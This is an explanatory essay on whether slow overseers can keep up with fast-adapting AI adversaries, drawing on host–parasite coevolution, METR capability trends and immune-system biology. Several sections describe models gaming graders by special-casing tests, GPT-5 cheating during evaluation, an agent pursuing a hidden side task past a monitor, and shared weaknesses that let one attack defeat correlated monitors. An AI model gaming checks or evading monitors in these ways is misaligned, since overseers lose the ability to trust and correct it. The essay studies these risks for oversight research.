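# Can slowly adapting overseers keep pace with faster-evolving adversaries?

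## The problem of overseeing something that adapts faster

A parasite is an organism or virus that lives on or in another organism, its host, and harms it by taking what it needs. Most parasites reproduce much faster than their hosts, and in far greater numbers, so natural selection has many more chances to improve them. An influenza virus goes through a generation in hours, while a human generation takes decades. Some hosts have died out, but many long-lived ones, including elephants, oaks and people, have survived. Biologists have spent decades working out how they did so despite the parasites' advantage.

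People who try to keep AI systems under control now face a similar problem. AI systems improve within months, while the laws and institutions that check them often take years to change. In biology, the slower side has survived in some cases, and researchers have used models, experiments and field records to test explanations for its survival. It is much less certain how much of this applies to AI.

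### Why parasites have not won

Hosts can evolve far more slowly than their enemies. RNA viruses, such as influenza and the coronaviruses, have generations that last hours, and one infected person carries tens of billions of virus particles, according to *Separation of evolutionary timescales in coevolving species* (Buckingham and Ashby, 2024). If a viral generation takes roughly ten hours and a human one roughly 25 years, the virus goes through about 22,000 generations for each human one. Insects that feed on long-lived trees also evolve much faster than the trees do.

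Biologists call it coevolution when two parties each change because of changes in the other. If a virus gets better at infecting a host population that never responds, the virus is adapting, but the two are not coevolving.

The contest depends on each side's adaptation rate, meaning how much its relevant ability changes per unit of calendar time. Short generations are only one factor in that rate. According to Buckingham and Ashby, a species' rate of evolution depends on how often mutations occur, how large their effects are, the size of the population, and how strongly selection favours some variants over others. A fast-breeding parasite may therefore adapt slowly if no useful mutations are available to it.

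A contest that neither side wins is usually named after the Red Queen, a term that comes from the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. In 1973 he proposed a "law of constant extinction": the probability that a species dies out is unrelated to how long it has existed (UChicago Medicine, *Evolutionary theorist Leigh Van Valen, PhD, 1935-2010*). But if species got steadily better at surviving, older lineages should die out less often. Van Valen's explanation was that a gain for one species makes life harder for the species around it, which then adapt, so the advantage never lasts. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country one must run hard just to stay in place.

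Biologists later applied the name to the faster contest between hosts and parasites, where "Red Queen dynamics" means that both sides keep adapting and neither gains a lasting advantage. Evidence for one use of the term does not necessarily support the other. Van Valen's evidence came from fossil lineages over millions of years, and some researchers attribute large-scale evolution mainly to changes in the physical environment. The term also doesn't explain how the slower side keeps up with the faster one.

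Part of the answer lies with the parasite. One that kills its host too quickly has less time to spread, so selection can hold back the harm it does. The rest lies with the host, which can respond at three levels:

- Germline evolution is inherited change in a host population, and it takes at least one host generation.
- Differences between individuals mean that a parasite well adapted to one host may be poorly adapted to the next.
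- Somatic adaptation is change in body cells within one lifetime, as when immune cells that recognise a pathogen multiply.

Only germline evolution faces the full mismatch of 22,000 generations to one. Differences between individuals already exist when the parasite arrives, so the host doesn't have to wait for them, and an immune response takes days or weeks. Buckingham and Ashby note that vertebrates can often keep pace with parasites through adaptive immunity, the part of the immune system that learns, and that over short periods it often drives the parasite's evolution. People usually state the puzzle by comparing generation times, which is the wrong comparison, at least for vertebrates. The puzzle is still hard for trees, which have no circulating immune cells and may stand in the same spot for centuries.

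### Two different adversaries

In the AI version, the slow party is an overseer, which is a person, institution or program that checks another system and can correct or stop it. Many overseers rely on monitors, which are programs (often AI models themselves) that read another system's behaviour and flag what looks wrong. The fast party is an adversary, meaning anything that adapts in ways that defeat the overseer, whether or not it intends to. Influenza, for example, has no intentions but still gets past immune systems every winter.

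Two quite different things fit that description, and arguments about AI oversight often run them together.

Some adversaries are people. Some of them attack AI systems directly, for instance by searching for wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Others use AI systems to attack something else, such as a company's network. These adversaries adapt deliberately by noticing which attempts failed and passing on the methods that worked, and they get a better tool each time a better model comes out. How fast they adapt therefore depends partly on AI progress and partly on things like money, skill and the fear of prosecution.

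The other adversary is an AI system whose training favours behaviour that checks miss. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader tests a piece of code and one attempt passes by special-casing the tests instead of solving the problem, that attempt gets full marks and training makes the trick more common. Nobody, including the model, needs to intend to deceive the grader. A virus variant that antibodies fail to bind spreads for much the same reason.

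There is direct evidence that models cheat. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, had AI models review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during testing in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, which would have made the test results useless. One would expect flawed grading to produce cheating, but finding it in a finished model does not prove that flawed grading was the cause.

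The distinction matters because the overseer has different options in each case. A developer controls training, and can repair the grader, retrain the model or decide not to release it. Nobody has that control over attackers, but they often leave traces and victims, which defenders can study afterwards. When training has favoured whatever a check overlooks, that check won't reveal the problem, so the overseer needs a second source of information. The two problems can also combine when an attacker exploits a weakness that training left behind.

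### How fast each side moves

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI progress over time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and, for most tasks, averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

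A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours; the agent is typically several times faster on those it completes. The agent's success rate on two-hour tasks is about 50% on average, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

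In November 2026, METR's staff estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

Law can take years to adapt. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days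 before the first of the original deadlines. For the first group of systems, more than six and a half years will have passed between the proposal and the start of the duties. This example gives a fair idea of the ordinary pace of regulation, though it doesn't show how fast regulators could act in an emergency.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 100 over a two-year rule-making cycle (2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100). Suppose officials begin drafting a rule when the best models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person one hour. If the trend holds, when the rule takes effect the best models will complete, half the time, tasks that take a person 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work.

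| What the overseer does | Time it takes | Doublings of the horizon | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR measures one model | 1–2 weeks at least | about 0.1 | 5–9% |
| EU postpones duties for AI in regulated products | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| EU postpones duties for other high-risk AI | 16 months | 4.4 | 22 times |
| A legislature completes a two-year rule | 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |

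Overseers work at different speeds. An evaluator that needs two weeks per model loses very little ground while it works. METR has still had trouble keeping up because its tasks became too easy and were slow to replace, a problem the table leaves out. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The update with longer tasks followed in November, a little over six months later, or about 1.8 doublings.

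The hundredfold figure depends only on the doubling time, which looks fairly solid as a description of METR's data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the numbers to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts that METR had left out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, growth over two years would be between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that shifts every horizon by the same factor wouldn't change the doubling time.

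A hundredfold increase in task length may not mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, multiplying task length by a given factor added roughly the same difficulty each time. The caution therefore matters more for interpreting past progress than for models' current horizons of many hours.

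*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more sweeping criticism by comparing benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the method, because the estimates were converted from a general index of AI capability rather than taken from METR's direct measurements. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but slower growth would, and Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. That finding covers one company over a few months, but if the pattern persists, a hundredfold is too high for real research work.

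Other evidence points towards faster change. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also examined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from the inside and concluded that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't do much to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

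### Task length and the ability to defeat checks

These figures all measure how much work a model can do. An overseer also needs to know how quickly the adversary gets better at defeating checks, which task length does not measure. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a computer can score. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out that the chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. A model's ability to hide what it does could improve greatly with only a modest gain in task length, or not improve at all while its task length grows a hundredfold.

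Tens of billions of virus particles provide tens of billions of chances for a useful mutation. But most mutations do not help the virus, and we can't tell from the count alone how often one gets past an immune system.

METR studies evasion separately. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model worked on a software task while, in some runs, pursuing a second task on the side. Another model reviewed its actions and tried to flag the side task, and its accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. Relative strength is more useful to an overseer than either model's time horizon, because it can stay constant while both models improve. If monitors gain strength as fast as the agents they watch, the length of tasks that agents can complete might grow a hundredfold while detection stays about where it started, which would be Red Queen dynamics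 in the strict sense. An overseer whose monitors cannot keep up has to find another advantage or slow the agents' improvement, as some proposals for slowing AI development would do.

Overseers can use stronger models too, but these may not help both sides equally. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, one of which was to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Designing new tests is the same work that held METR up between May and November. By contrast, a program can often verify whether an attempt to break into a computer system has succeeded, and reinforcement learning has brought its largest gains on tasks that can be verified this way. While this difference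 lasts, better models will probably help attackers more than they help the people who have to design new checks.

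## Mathematical models of slow hosts and fast parasites

In some mathematical models, a host keeps pace with a virus that goes through thousands of generations for each one of the host's, while in others the virus wins easily, as one would expect. Modellers can change one assumption at a time, such as how fast the virus evolves or how varied the host is, and see how the outcome changes. Nobody can rerun the contest that way in nature.

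### Why it pays to be rare

In the simplest models, a parasite can infect a host only if their types match. Suppose there are two types of host, A and B, and two types of parasite, a and b. Parasite a can infect only A hosts, and parasite b only B hosts. Biologists call this a matching-allele model (an allele is a version of a gene).

Suppose 80% of hosts are type A and the rest are type B, and parasites start evenly split between type a, which matches A, and type b, which matches B. A type a parasite that lands on a random host finds a match 80% of the time, and a type b parasite 20% of the time. If only matched parasites reproduce, the ratio of a to b goes from 1:1 to 4:1 after one parasite generation, 16:1 after two and 64:1 after three. By then more than 98% of the parasites are type a, and the hosts may not have reproduced yet.

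When the hosts breed, nearly every A host is infected and almost no B host is. If an infection halves a host's offspring, type A falls from 80% of the hosts to about 67% in the next host generation, then to 50%, then to 33%. But b parasites now find a match twice as often as a parasites, so they start to multiply, and eventually the B hosts suffer in turn.

This is negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage shrinks as it becomes more common. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* (Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen, 2020) describes the resulting cycle. A rare host type spreads, but the parasites that match it catch up and reduce its numbers before it can take over.

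Speed can even work against the parasite. After ten parasite generations against the original host population, type-a parasites would outnumber type-b parasites by about a million to one. A population of 100,000 parasites would then probably contain no type-b parasites. When the hosts shifted towards type B, the parasites couldn't adapt until a mutation produced a type-b parasite or one arrived from elsewhere. Models of many local populations linked by migration show a similar effect. More mutants and migrants generally helped a species adapt to its local opponent, but shorter generations didn't always help the parasite. Where genetic variation was scarce, shorter generations made selection on the parasite stronger and left it less able to follow a changing host.

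The example assumed that the hosts were varied to begin with, and without that variety their prospects are much worse. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, analysed a similar matching game, including the case where mutations are so rare that each population nearly always consists of a single type. In that case, a safe host population stays safe until the parasite produces a matching mutant, then suffers until it produces a mutant of its own that escapes. Their formula implies that, under strong selection, the host is safe only about one-eleventh of the time if the parasite's mutants arrive ten times as often as the host's, and about 1% of the time if they arrive a hundred times as often.

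Veller and colleagues proved that in this kind of contest, when mutations are rare, anything that speeds up one side's evolution helps that side, whether it is more mutation, shorter generations, a larger population or stronger selection. A matching model can therefore explain the survival of a very slow host only if the host is already varied when the parasite adapts to it.

### When the parasite responds first

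Many traits, such as a host's resistance or a parasite's infectiousness, vary by degree instead of coming in types. In contests over such traits, a fast parasite may stop evolving because no change in its trait would improve its fitness.

Buckingham and Ashby's 2024 method assumes that the parasite evolves so quickly that it reaches its best available response before the host changes at all. If *h* is the host's trait and *p* the parasite's, every value of *h* has a best response p̂(*h*). The modeller then only has to follow the host as it slowly changes, with the parasite always at p̂(*h*).

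To find out where the pair will settle, one needs the selection gradient on each side, which is the direction and strength of the push that selection gives to a trait. Call these gradients s_H for the host and s_P for the parasite. At a resting point both are zero. Populations that start near the resting point will return to it if two conditions hold there:

- ∂s_P/∂*p* < 0. With the host held still, selection pushes a displaced parasite back to its best response.
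- ∂s_H/∂*h* + (∂s_H/∂*p*)(dp̂/d*h*) < 0. If the host's trait shifts slightly and the parasite responds in full, the combined effect pushes the host back.

An invented example shows how a fast parasite can help return both traits to their resting point. Let *h* be the host's resistance and *p* the parasite's infectivity, both measured from that point, with selection of strength s_H = 2*h* − 3*p* on the host and s_P = *h* − *p* on the parasite. The parasite's best response is then *p* = *h*. Suppose the host gains one unit of resistance. If the parasite didn't change, selection would push resistance up with a strength of 2, and resistance would keep increasing. A fast parasite gains one unit of infectivity almost immediately, which subtracts 3 from that push, perhaps because resistance that no longer works still lowers the host's fitness. The net push is −1, so resistance falls back towards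 the resting point.

If both sides evolve at the same speed, the parasite responds too late. The host has already moved further away, then overshoots on its way back, and the swings in both grow. With these numbers, the two settle only if the parasite evolves more than twice as fast as the host.

The condition is simpler when the host, too, would settle at an equilibrium if the other side did not evolve. *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* models the evolution of a pathogen's deadliness and its host's recovery rate as a game, and the outcome is stable if the slopes of the two best responses multiply to less than 1. For example, if each side responds to a change in the other with a change half as large, a one-unit shift in the host causes a half-unit shift in the parasite, which in turn shifts the host by a quarter of a unit, and the disturbance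 dies away.

Buckingham and Ashby found that faster parasite mutation had a stabilising effect in a simulated disease where resistant hosts reproduced more slowly. When the parasite mutated 100 times as fast as the host, the host and parasite traits both settled at an intermediate level, and the host population could then split into two types. When the two mutated at equal rates, both traits fell to zero.

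A fast parasite can also set off cycles that would not occur at equal speeds, if a small change in the host calls for a large change in the parasite's best response. Buckingham and Ashby drew this case by hand to show that it was possible. In another of their simulations, a parasite that mutated 20 times as fast as its host split into two strains that differed in deadliness, but it did not split when the rates were equal.

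Even at a resting point, where selection has stopped changing the traits, many of the hosts may still be infected.

### How a long life can speed up resistance

Buckingham and Ashby assumed that the host evolves slowly. In *Rate of resistance evolution and polymorphism in long- and short-lived hosts*, Bruns, Hood and Antonovics (2014) questioned whether long-lived hosts are slow to evolve resistance.

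In their main model, a single gene controls resistance, and each host carries one copy, either susceptible or resistant. The disease sterilises its hosts without killing them, and they never recover, so they keep infecting others for the rest of their lives. The resistant version took less time to rise from a frequency of 10% to 99% in long-lived hosts than in short-lived ones, even though long-lived hosts had longer generations.

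Long-lived hosts spend more years at risk, and those that catch the disease also spread it for longer. In the model, before resistance spreads, the infected share of the population settles at 1 − μ/β, where μ is the yearly death rate and β the transmission rate. If β is 0.5, that share is 60% for hosts that live five years on average and 96% for hosts that live fifty. A gene that halves susceptibility lowers the yearly infection rate by 0.15 among the short-lived hosts and by 0.24 among the long-lived ones, so it spreads faster in the long-lived population.

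That calculation assumes both kinds of host have the same yearly birth rate, which favors the long-lived ones. But Bruns and colleagues got much the same result when they made long-lived hosts breed less or start breeding later. The result also held for diseases that kill, if they were deadly enough. For mild ones it reversed, and resistance took longer to spread in long-lived hosts.

A more serious limitation is that the pathogen in these models never evolves. The models show how soon a host population can respond to a fixed threat, which is only part of keeping up with an evolving one. Long-lived hosts were also more likely to end up all resistant, while short-lived populations more often kept a mixture. In a matching model, that mixture protects the hosts. If a parasite later evolves to overcome the resistance gene, the all-resistant population it faces will be uniform.

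A lack of resistance also does more harm to longer-lived hosts. The researchers used field data on anther smut, a fungal disease that sterilises plants of the carnation family, to simulate the disease spreading at the rate seen in one species through a host with the lifespan of another. At the high rates seen in two short-lived species, the disease persisted in every host except *Silene acaulis*, which lives for more than a century. It drove that host to extinction and so died out too.

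### Several defences at once

The models so far give each side a single trait, but real hosts usually have several defences. Wild parsnip, for example, resists the parsnip webworm, a caterpillar, partly through when it flowers and partly through insecticidal chemicals. In 2012 Tucker Gilman, Scott Nuismer and Tony Jhwueng published a model in *Nature* that allowed for several defences. According to NIMBioS's *Escaping Parasites and Pathogens* (2012), an announcement from the US institute where Gilman worked, the model showed that victims can gain the advantage when several traits govern the interaction.

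A host can escape a parasite through any one trait, so the parasite has to keep up in all of them. Gilman made the same point about predators, which have to find, catch and then subdue their prey, and can fail at any stage.

The model covered two kinds of trait. With a difference trait, the attacker does best by exceeding the victim's value. For example, a weevil that feeds on camellia seeds needs a snout long enough to get through the fruit wall. With a matching trait, the attacker has to match the victim's value, as when a moth must lay its eggs while its host plant is in flower. In both cases, the victim was more likely to escape when there were more traits.

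*Multidimensional coevolution, no oscillation overthruster required* (2012), a commentary on the model, points out that the mathematical analysis held the genetic variation in the traits fixed, while the simulations let it evolve. Letting it evolve revealed a further advantage for victims. The figures below assume that a mutation's effect on one trait was unrelated to its effect on the others.

| Number of traits | Correlation between the victim's defences (difference traits) | Victim's genetic variance as a multiple of the exploiter's (matching traits) |
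| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 2.0 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 2.4 |
| 4 | −0.26 | 3.5 |
| 8 | −0.09 | 6.8 |

The last column grows because a parasite matched to the average host does worst against hosts at the extremes, so selection spreads the hosts out. A population's response to selection in one generation is proportional to its genetic variance, so with eight traits the same strength of selection moves the host nearly seven times as far as the parasite. That can't make up for the 22,000 generations a virus goes through in one human generation. If this model is to explain the host's survival, much of the reason has to be that the parasite must keep up in every trait at once.

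In the middle column, the average correlation between defences gets less negative as the number of traits grows. A negative correlation is a handicap because hosts with one strong defence tend to be weak in another, which makes it harder for selection to improve both. Some of the change is arithmetic, because two traits can have a correlation as low as −1, but the average correlation among eight traits can't go below −1/7, or about −0.14. A more informative measure is how much hosts vary in the total strength of their defences. If all the traits vary equally, two traits give 19% of the variation that independent traits would, four give 23% and eight give 38%. The handicap therefore shrinks as traits are added, but much less than the correlations do.

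Several weak defences can together protect a host fairly well. Suppose a host has five, each with a 20% chance of stopping a given attack, and needs only one to work. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the host survives 67% of attacks.

Now suppose all five defences depend on the same signalling molecule, and half of the parasites can block it, which makes every defence useless against them. Each defence stops 40% of attacks by the other half, so its overall success rate is still 20%, and anyone who tested the defences separately would see no difference. But the five together now stop only 46% of attacks (half of 1 − 0.6⁵). Adding more defences hardly helps, because twenty that rely on the molecule can never stop more than 50% of attacks, whereas twenty independent ones would stop 99%. If all the defences always failed on the same attacks, five would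 stop only 20%, the same as one.

A fast-evolving parasite makes the shared weakness worse over time. Parasites that can block the molecule leave more offspring, so their share of the population will soon rise above half. This problem also arises for AI monitors that make the same mistakes as each other.

The host in the worked example is hurt because one attack defeats several defences. This kind of dependence is different from the genetic correlations in the model, which describe how traits vary from one host to another. Strong genetic correlations could help the victim. When mutations affected all eight traits together, the victim's variance rose to 14 times the exploiter's.

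The host also benefits from having more traits only if the parasite must get past all of them. If getting past any one is enough, each extra trait hurts the host by giving the parasite another way in. A host with five entry points, each of which keeps the parasite out 80% of the time, keeps it out altogether only 33% of the time.

### The Red King effect

In some models, evolving slowly is an advantage. Mutualisms are relationships that benefit both species, as when an alga and a bacterium each make a nutrient the other needs. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that the species that evolves more slowly in a mutualism is likely to get more than its share of the benefits.

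Suppose two partner species can settle on either of two arrangements. One gives the first species a benefit of 2 and the second a benefit of 1, and the other reverses these. Both species do better under either arrangement than if they fail to coordinate. If one species hardly changes, the other does best by adapting to it, even if that means taking the smaller share. Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this to bargaining, where a party that can't change its position can extract concessions.

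This result depends on both sides preferring some agreement to none, so it doesn't explain how slow hosts survive parasites. In the matching game, one side gains exactly what the other loses, so a host that doesn't change is an easier target.

Even in mutualisms, the Red King effect holds only under some conditions. Veller and colleagues found that a longer generation time gave no lasting advantage when mutations were rare. The lasting effect came mainly from weaker selection on the slower species, and only when the payoffs for failing to coordinate were low enough. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that rewards between partners, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could shift the advantage between the slower and faster species.

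### Losing types by chance

Rarity protects a host type only if the type doesn't die out while it is rare. In a matching model, every type repeatedly becomes rare, and in a small population it may then disappear by chance. Suppose 5% of hosts belong to a rare type and the population crashes to 20 survivors, chosen at random. The chance that none is of the rare type is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 200 survivors, it is about 1 in 29,000.

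Parasites make such crashes more likely. When parasites are common, host numbers fall; the parasites then run short of hosts and decline, and the hosts recover. Many early models left out these swings by assuming that populations were infinite or constant in size. Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues (2013), in *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen*, included both the swings and chance in a model and found that one type soon took over and the cycles collapsed.

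To test how far this depends on the details, Schenk and colleagues compared several models of the same matching contest, with two types on each side, running each model 1,000 times per setting to see how soon any type disappeared. In small and intermediate populations, types generally vanished sooner when population size could change. In larger populations, competition among members of the same species helped preserve variety. When the researchers started with twenty types on each side and allowed no new ones, the number of types fell exponentially.

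The cycles came back when individuals could occasionally produce offspring of a different type, through mutation or recombination. Schenk and colleagues suggest that recombination may be especially valuable to slow hosts because it lets them recover lost types. A combination of genes can disappear while its parts survive in different individuals, and sex can put those parts back together. Biologists have tested this idea in the laboratory.

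The cycles are less universal than the simplest model implies. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, surveyed 219 theoretical papers and found that the most important assumptions are whether population sizes can change and which parasites can infect which hosts. Changing population sizes usually damp the cycles or make them less likely. Close matching between parasite and host types tends to produce fast cycles, while parasites that differ in how many host types they can infect tend to produce slower cycles or a stable mixture. The review also notes that either side can drive the other extinct.

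## How immune systems adapt within one lifetime

In nearly all of these models, a host keeps the defences it has at birth, and only its descendants can do better. Vertebrates can also adapt during their lives. Their blood and tissues hold a huge population of B cells and T cells, white blood cells that differ in what they can bind, and the ones that bind a pathogen multiply. During a response, these cells double every half day to two days, according to *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory* (Schnaack and Nourmohammad, 2021). A virus with a ten-hour generation goes through 22,000 generations for each human one, but only about one to five for each generation of these cells.

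That nearly closes the gap in speed. But cells that vary at random will sometimes attack the body, and the first response to a new pathogen still takes one to two weeks. Much of the rest of the immune system makes sense as a way to cope with these two problems.

### Shuffled receptors

Each B or T cell carries many copies of one receptor, a surface protein that binds to particular molecular shapes. Antibodies are B cell receptors that the cell releases into the blood. As it develops, each cell builds its own receptor gene by joining short segments of DNA, which come in types labelled V, D and J. This lets people make billions of different receptors even though they have only about 20,000 genes.

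Some of the variety comes from the choice of segments. An antibody combines a heavy chain with a light chain. *Strategies for B-Cell Receptor Repertoire Analysis in Primary Immunodeficiencies* counts at least 38 working V segments, 25 D segments and 6 J segments for the human heavy chain, which gives 5,700 combinations. The numbers vary between people, and *Longitudinal analysis of drift in the circulating human antibody repertoire* puts the total closer to 10,000. Pairing 5,700 heavy chains with 324 possible light chains gives about 1.8 million combinations.

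Far more variety comes from the joins between segments, where enzymes trim away some DNA letters and add others at random. This multiplies the variety at least 500,000 times, taking the estimated total above 10¹².

Such totals are rough and overstate the variety a person has in practice. *The Pipeline Repertoire for Ig-Seq Analysis* gives a theoretical maximum of about 10¹⁴ antibodies but an effective repertoire of about 10¹¹. Some joins are also much more likely than others. Boehm and Giorgetti (2026), in *The Structure of Vertebrate Antigen Receptor Repertoires*, cite a comparison of one class of T cells in which any two people shared about 7,000 times as many receptor sequences as the theory predicted.

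Boehm and Giorgetti measure variety in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely alternatives. T cell receptors have two chains, and one of them carries about 17 bits in zebrafish and 27 in elephants. Ten more bits means about 1,000 times the variety. The joins account for the whole difference, contributing about 4 bits in the fish and 16 in the elephant.

An animal can survive with much less receptor variety. The minifish *Paedocypris*, the smallest known vertebrate, has only about 50,000 B and T cells, and many of them carry the same receptors. Boehm and Giorgetti infer that each receptor must bind a wide range of targets. They also describe a patient with an inherited immune deficiency that a chance mutation partly reversed. The patient's T cells had about a tenth of the normal variety in one receptor chain but still gave protection for at least two decades.

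### Removing cells that attack the body

A random receptor may fit one of the body's own molecules just as well as it fits a virus. Inherited receptors rarely cause this problem, because they are much the same in every member of a species and natural selection has had time to remove the dangerous ones. Selection can't remove a receptor that arose last week in a single cell, so the body has to test its cells one by one.

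T cells mature in the thymus, a small organ behind the breastbone, where other cells display samples of proteins from all over the body. Developing T cells that bind these samples strongly usually die. B cells go through a similar test in the bone marrow. Some self-reactive cells survive these tests, and regulatory T cells suppress many of them.

When these safeguards fail, the result can be an autoimmune disease such as type 1 diabetes, in which T cells destroy the cells that make insulin. Strict testing can also make some pathogens harder to detect, because the receptors discarded for binding to the body's own molecules might also have bound to similar molecules on a pathogen.

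Boehm and Giorgetti argue that receptor variety and testing for self-attack increased together over evolutionary time. The first vertebrates with shuffled receptors probably had so few kinds that self-attack was a minor risk. An enzyme that adds random DNA letters where gene segments join would have been dangerous then, and became worth having only when the tests could handle the resulting receptors. This account is reconstructed from living species and is partly guesswork. For example, nobody knows how long early vertebrates went without the later safeguards.

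### Improving a receptor by mutation

When a new pathogen arrives, very few cells carry a receptor that fits it, and those cells start to divide. A cell whose descendants double every half day has about 1,000 of them after five days. At one doubling every two days, reaching that number takes twenty days.

B cells also change as they multiply. Some gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen, where an enzyme damages their antibody genes and faulty repair leaves mutations. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* (Pae, Schwan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual estimate of one mutation per 1,000 DNA letters per cell division. *Immunoglobulins or Antibodies* puts this at roughly a million times the rate of spontaneous mutation in other cells. The relevant stretches of the two antibody genes total about 700 letters,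 so each daughter cell gains about 0.7 mutations on average.

The mutated B cells then compete for help from a limited number of T cells. Those that bind the pathogen better get more help and divide more. Over several rounds of mutation and selection, binding can become up to 10,000 times as strong. Zuo, Gautam and colleagues (2025) reported in *Somatic hypermutation unlocks antibody specificities beyond the primary repertoire* that mutation can also let B cells bind targets that no receptor in the starting population could.

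This account left a puzzle, because most mutations make an antibody worse and the cells with the best antibodies divide the most, so they should ruin their own antibodies. If a successful cell divides ten times in a row, and each daughter has a two-thirds chance of keeping the heavy-chain gene unchanged, only about 18 of its 1,024 descendants would still have the original version (1,024 × (2/3)¹⁰).

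Pae and colleagues checked this in mice. They sequenced cells from 12 germinal centres that the descendants of a single B cell had largely taken over, and on average about a third of the cells carried what was probably the founder's heavy-chain gene. When they simulated the same process with a constant mutation rate, only 21 of 120,000 runs produced a share that large. Fast-dividing cells seem to avoid mutation because it happens in a quiet phase of the cell cycle that they skip until their last division. When the researchers made B cells divide rapidly, mutation stopped for two days and then resumed at nearly its normal rate.

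*Regulated somatic hypermutation enhances antibody affinity maturation* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from a second team, which studied mice given either a COVID-19 vaccine or a standard test antigen. B cells with better antibodies divided more but mutated less per division. Good binders therefore mostly copy themselves, and the population can quickly test variants of the poor ones without losing the good antibodies it already has. Both studies used mice, and the second team had not yet confirmed its result in people, according to Rockefeller University's *New understanding of B cell mutation strategies could have implications for vaccines*.

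High mutation rates carry another risk, because the enzyme that causes the mutations sometimes alters the wrong gene. Rockefeller University attributes most human B cell lymphomas to such errors. These cancers are exceptions, since immune cells normally protect the body they live in, but nobody can assume that AI monitors will protect the people who rely on them.

### Memory, and what a child inherits

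Most of the new cells die after the infection, but some remain as memory cells, often for decades. If the pathogen returns, two to three times as many memory cells start dividing as untrained cells would, and they start one to two days earlier. After that, both kinds double at about the same rate. To catch up, untrained cells therefore need one to two days plus the time for 1 to 1.6 doublings. Schnaack and Nourmohammad estimate the total delay at 1.5 to 5 days.

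A few days matter a great deal because pathogens can multiply quickly. One that doubled every ten hours unchecked would grow 12-fold in a day and a half and about 4,000-fold in five days. Memory B cells also tend to start with better receptors, since many have already been through a germinal centre.

Almost none of this adaptation passes to the next generation. A mother's antibodies protect her baby for some months, but then the child has to build its own immune memory. Children inherit the equipment for doing so: the gene segments, the enzymes that join and mutate them, and the organs that test the results. That equipment evolves as slowly as the host does. The arrangement works as long as pathogens don't attack the equipment itself. HIV is so hard to fight partly because it infects the T cells that B cells depend on for help.

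### Holding out until the specific response arrives

A pathogen that doubled every ten hours without resistance would grow more than 100,000-fold in one week and about 13 billion-fold in two. Few animals would survive long enough to mount their first specific immune response if they had no other defenses.

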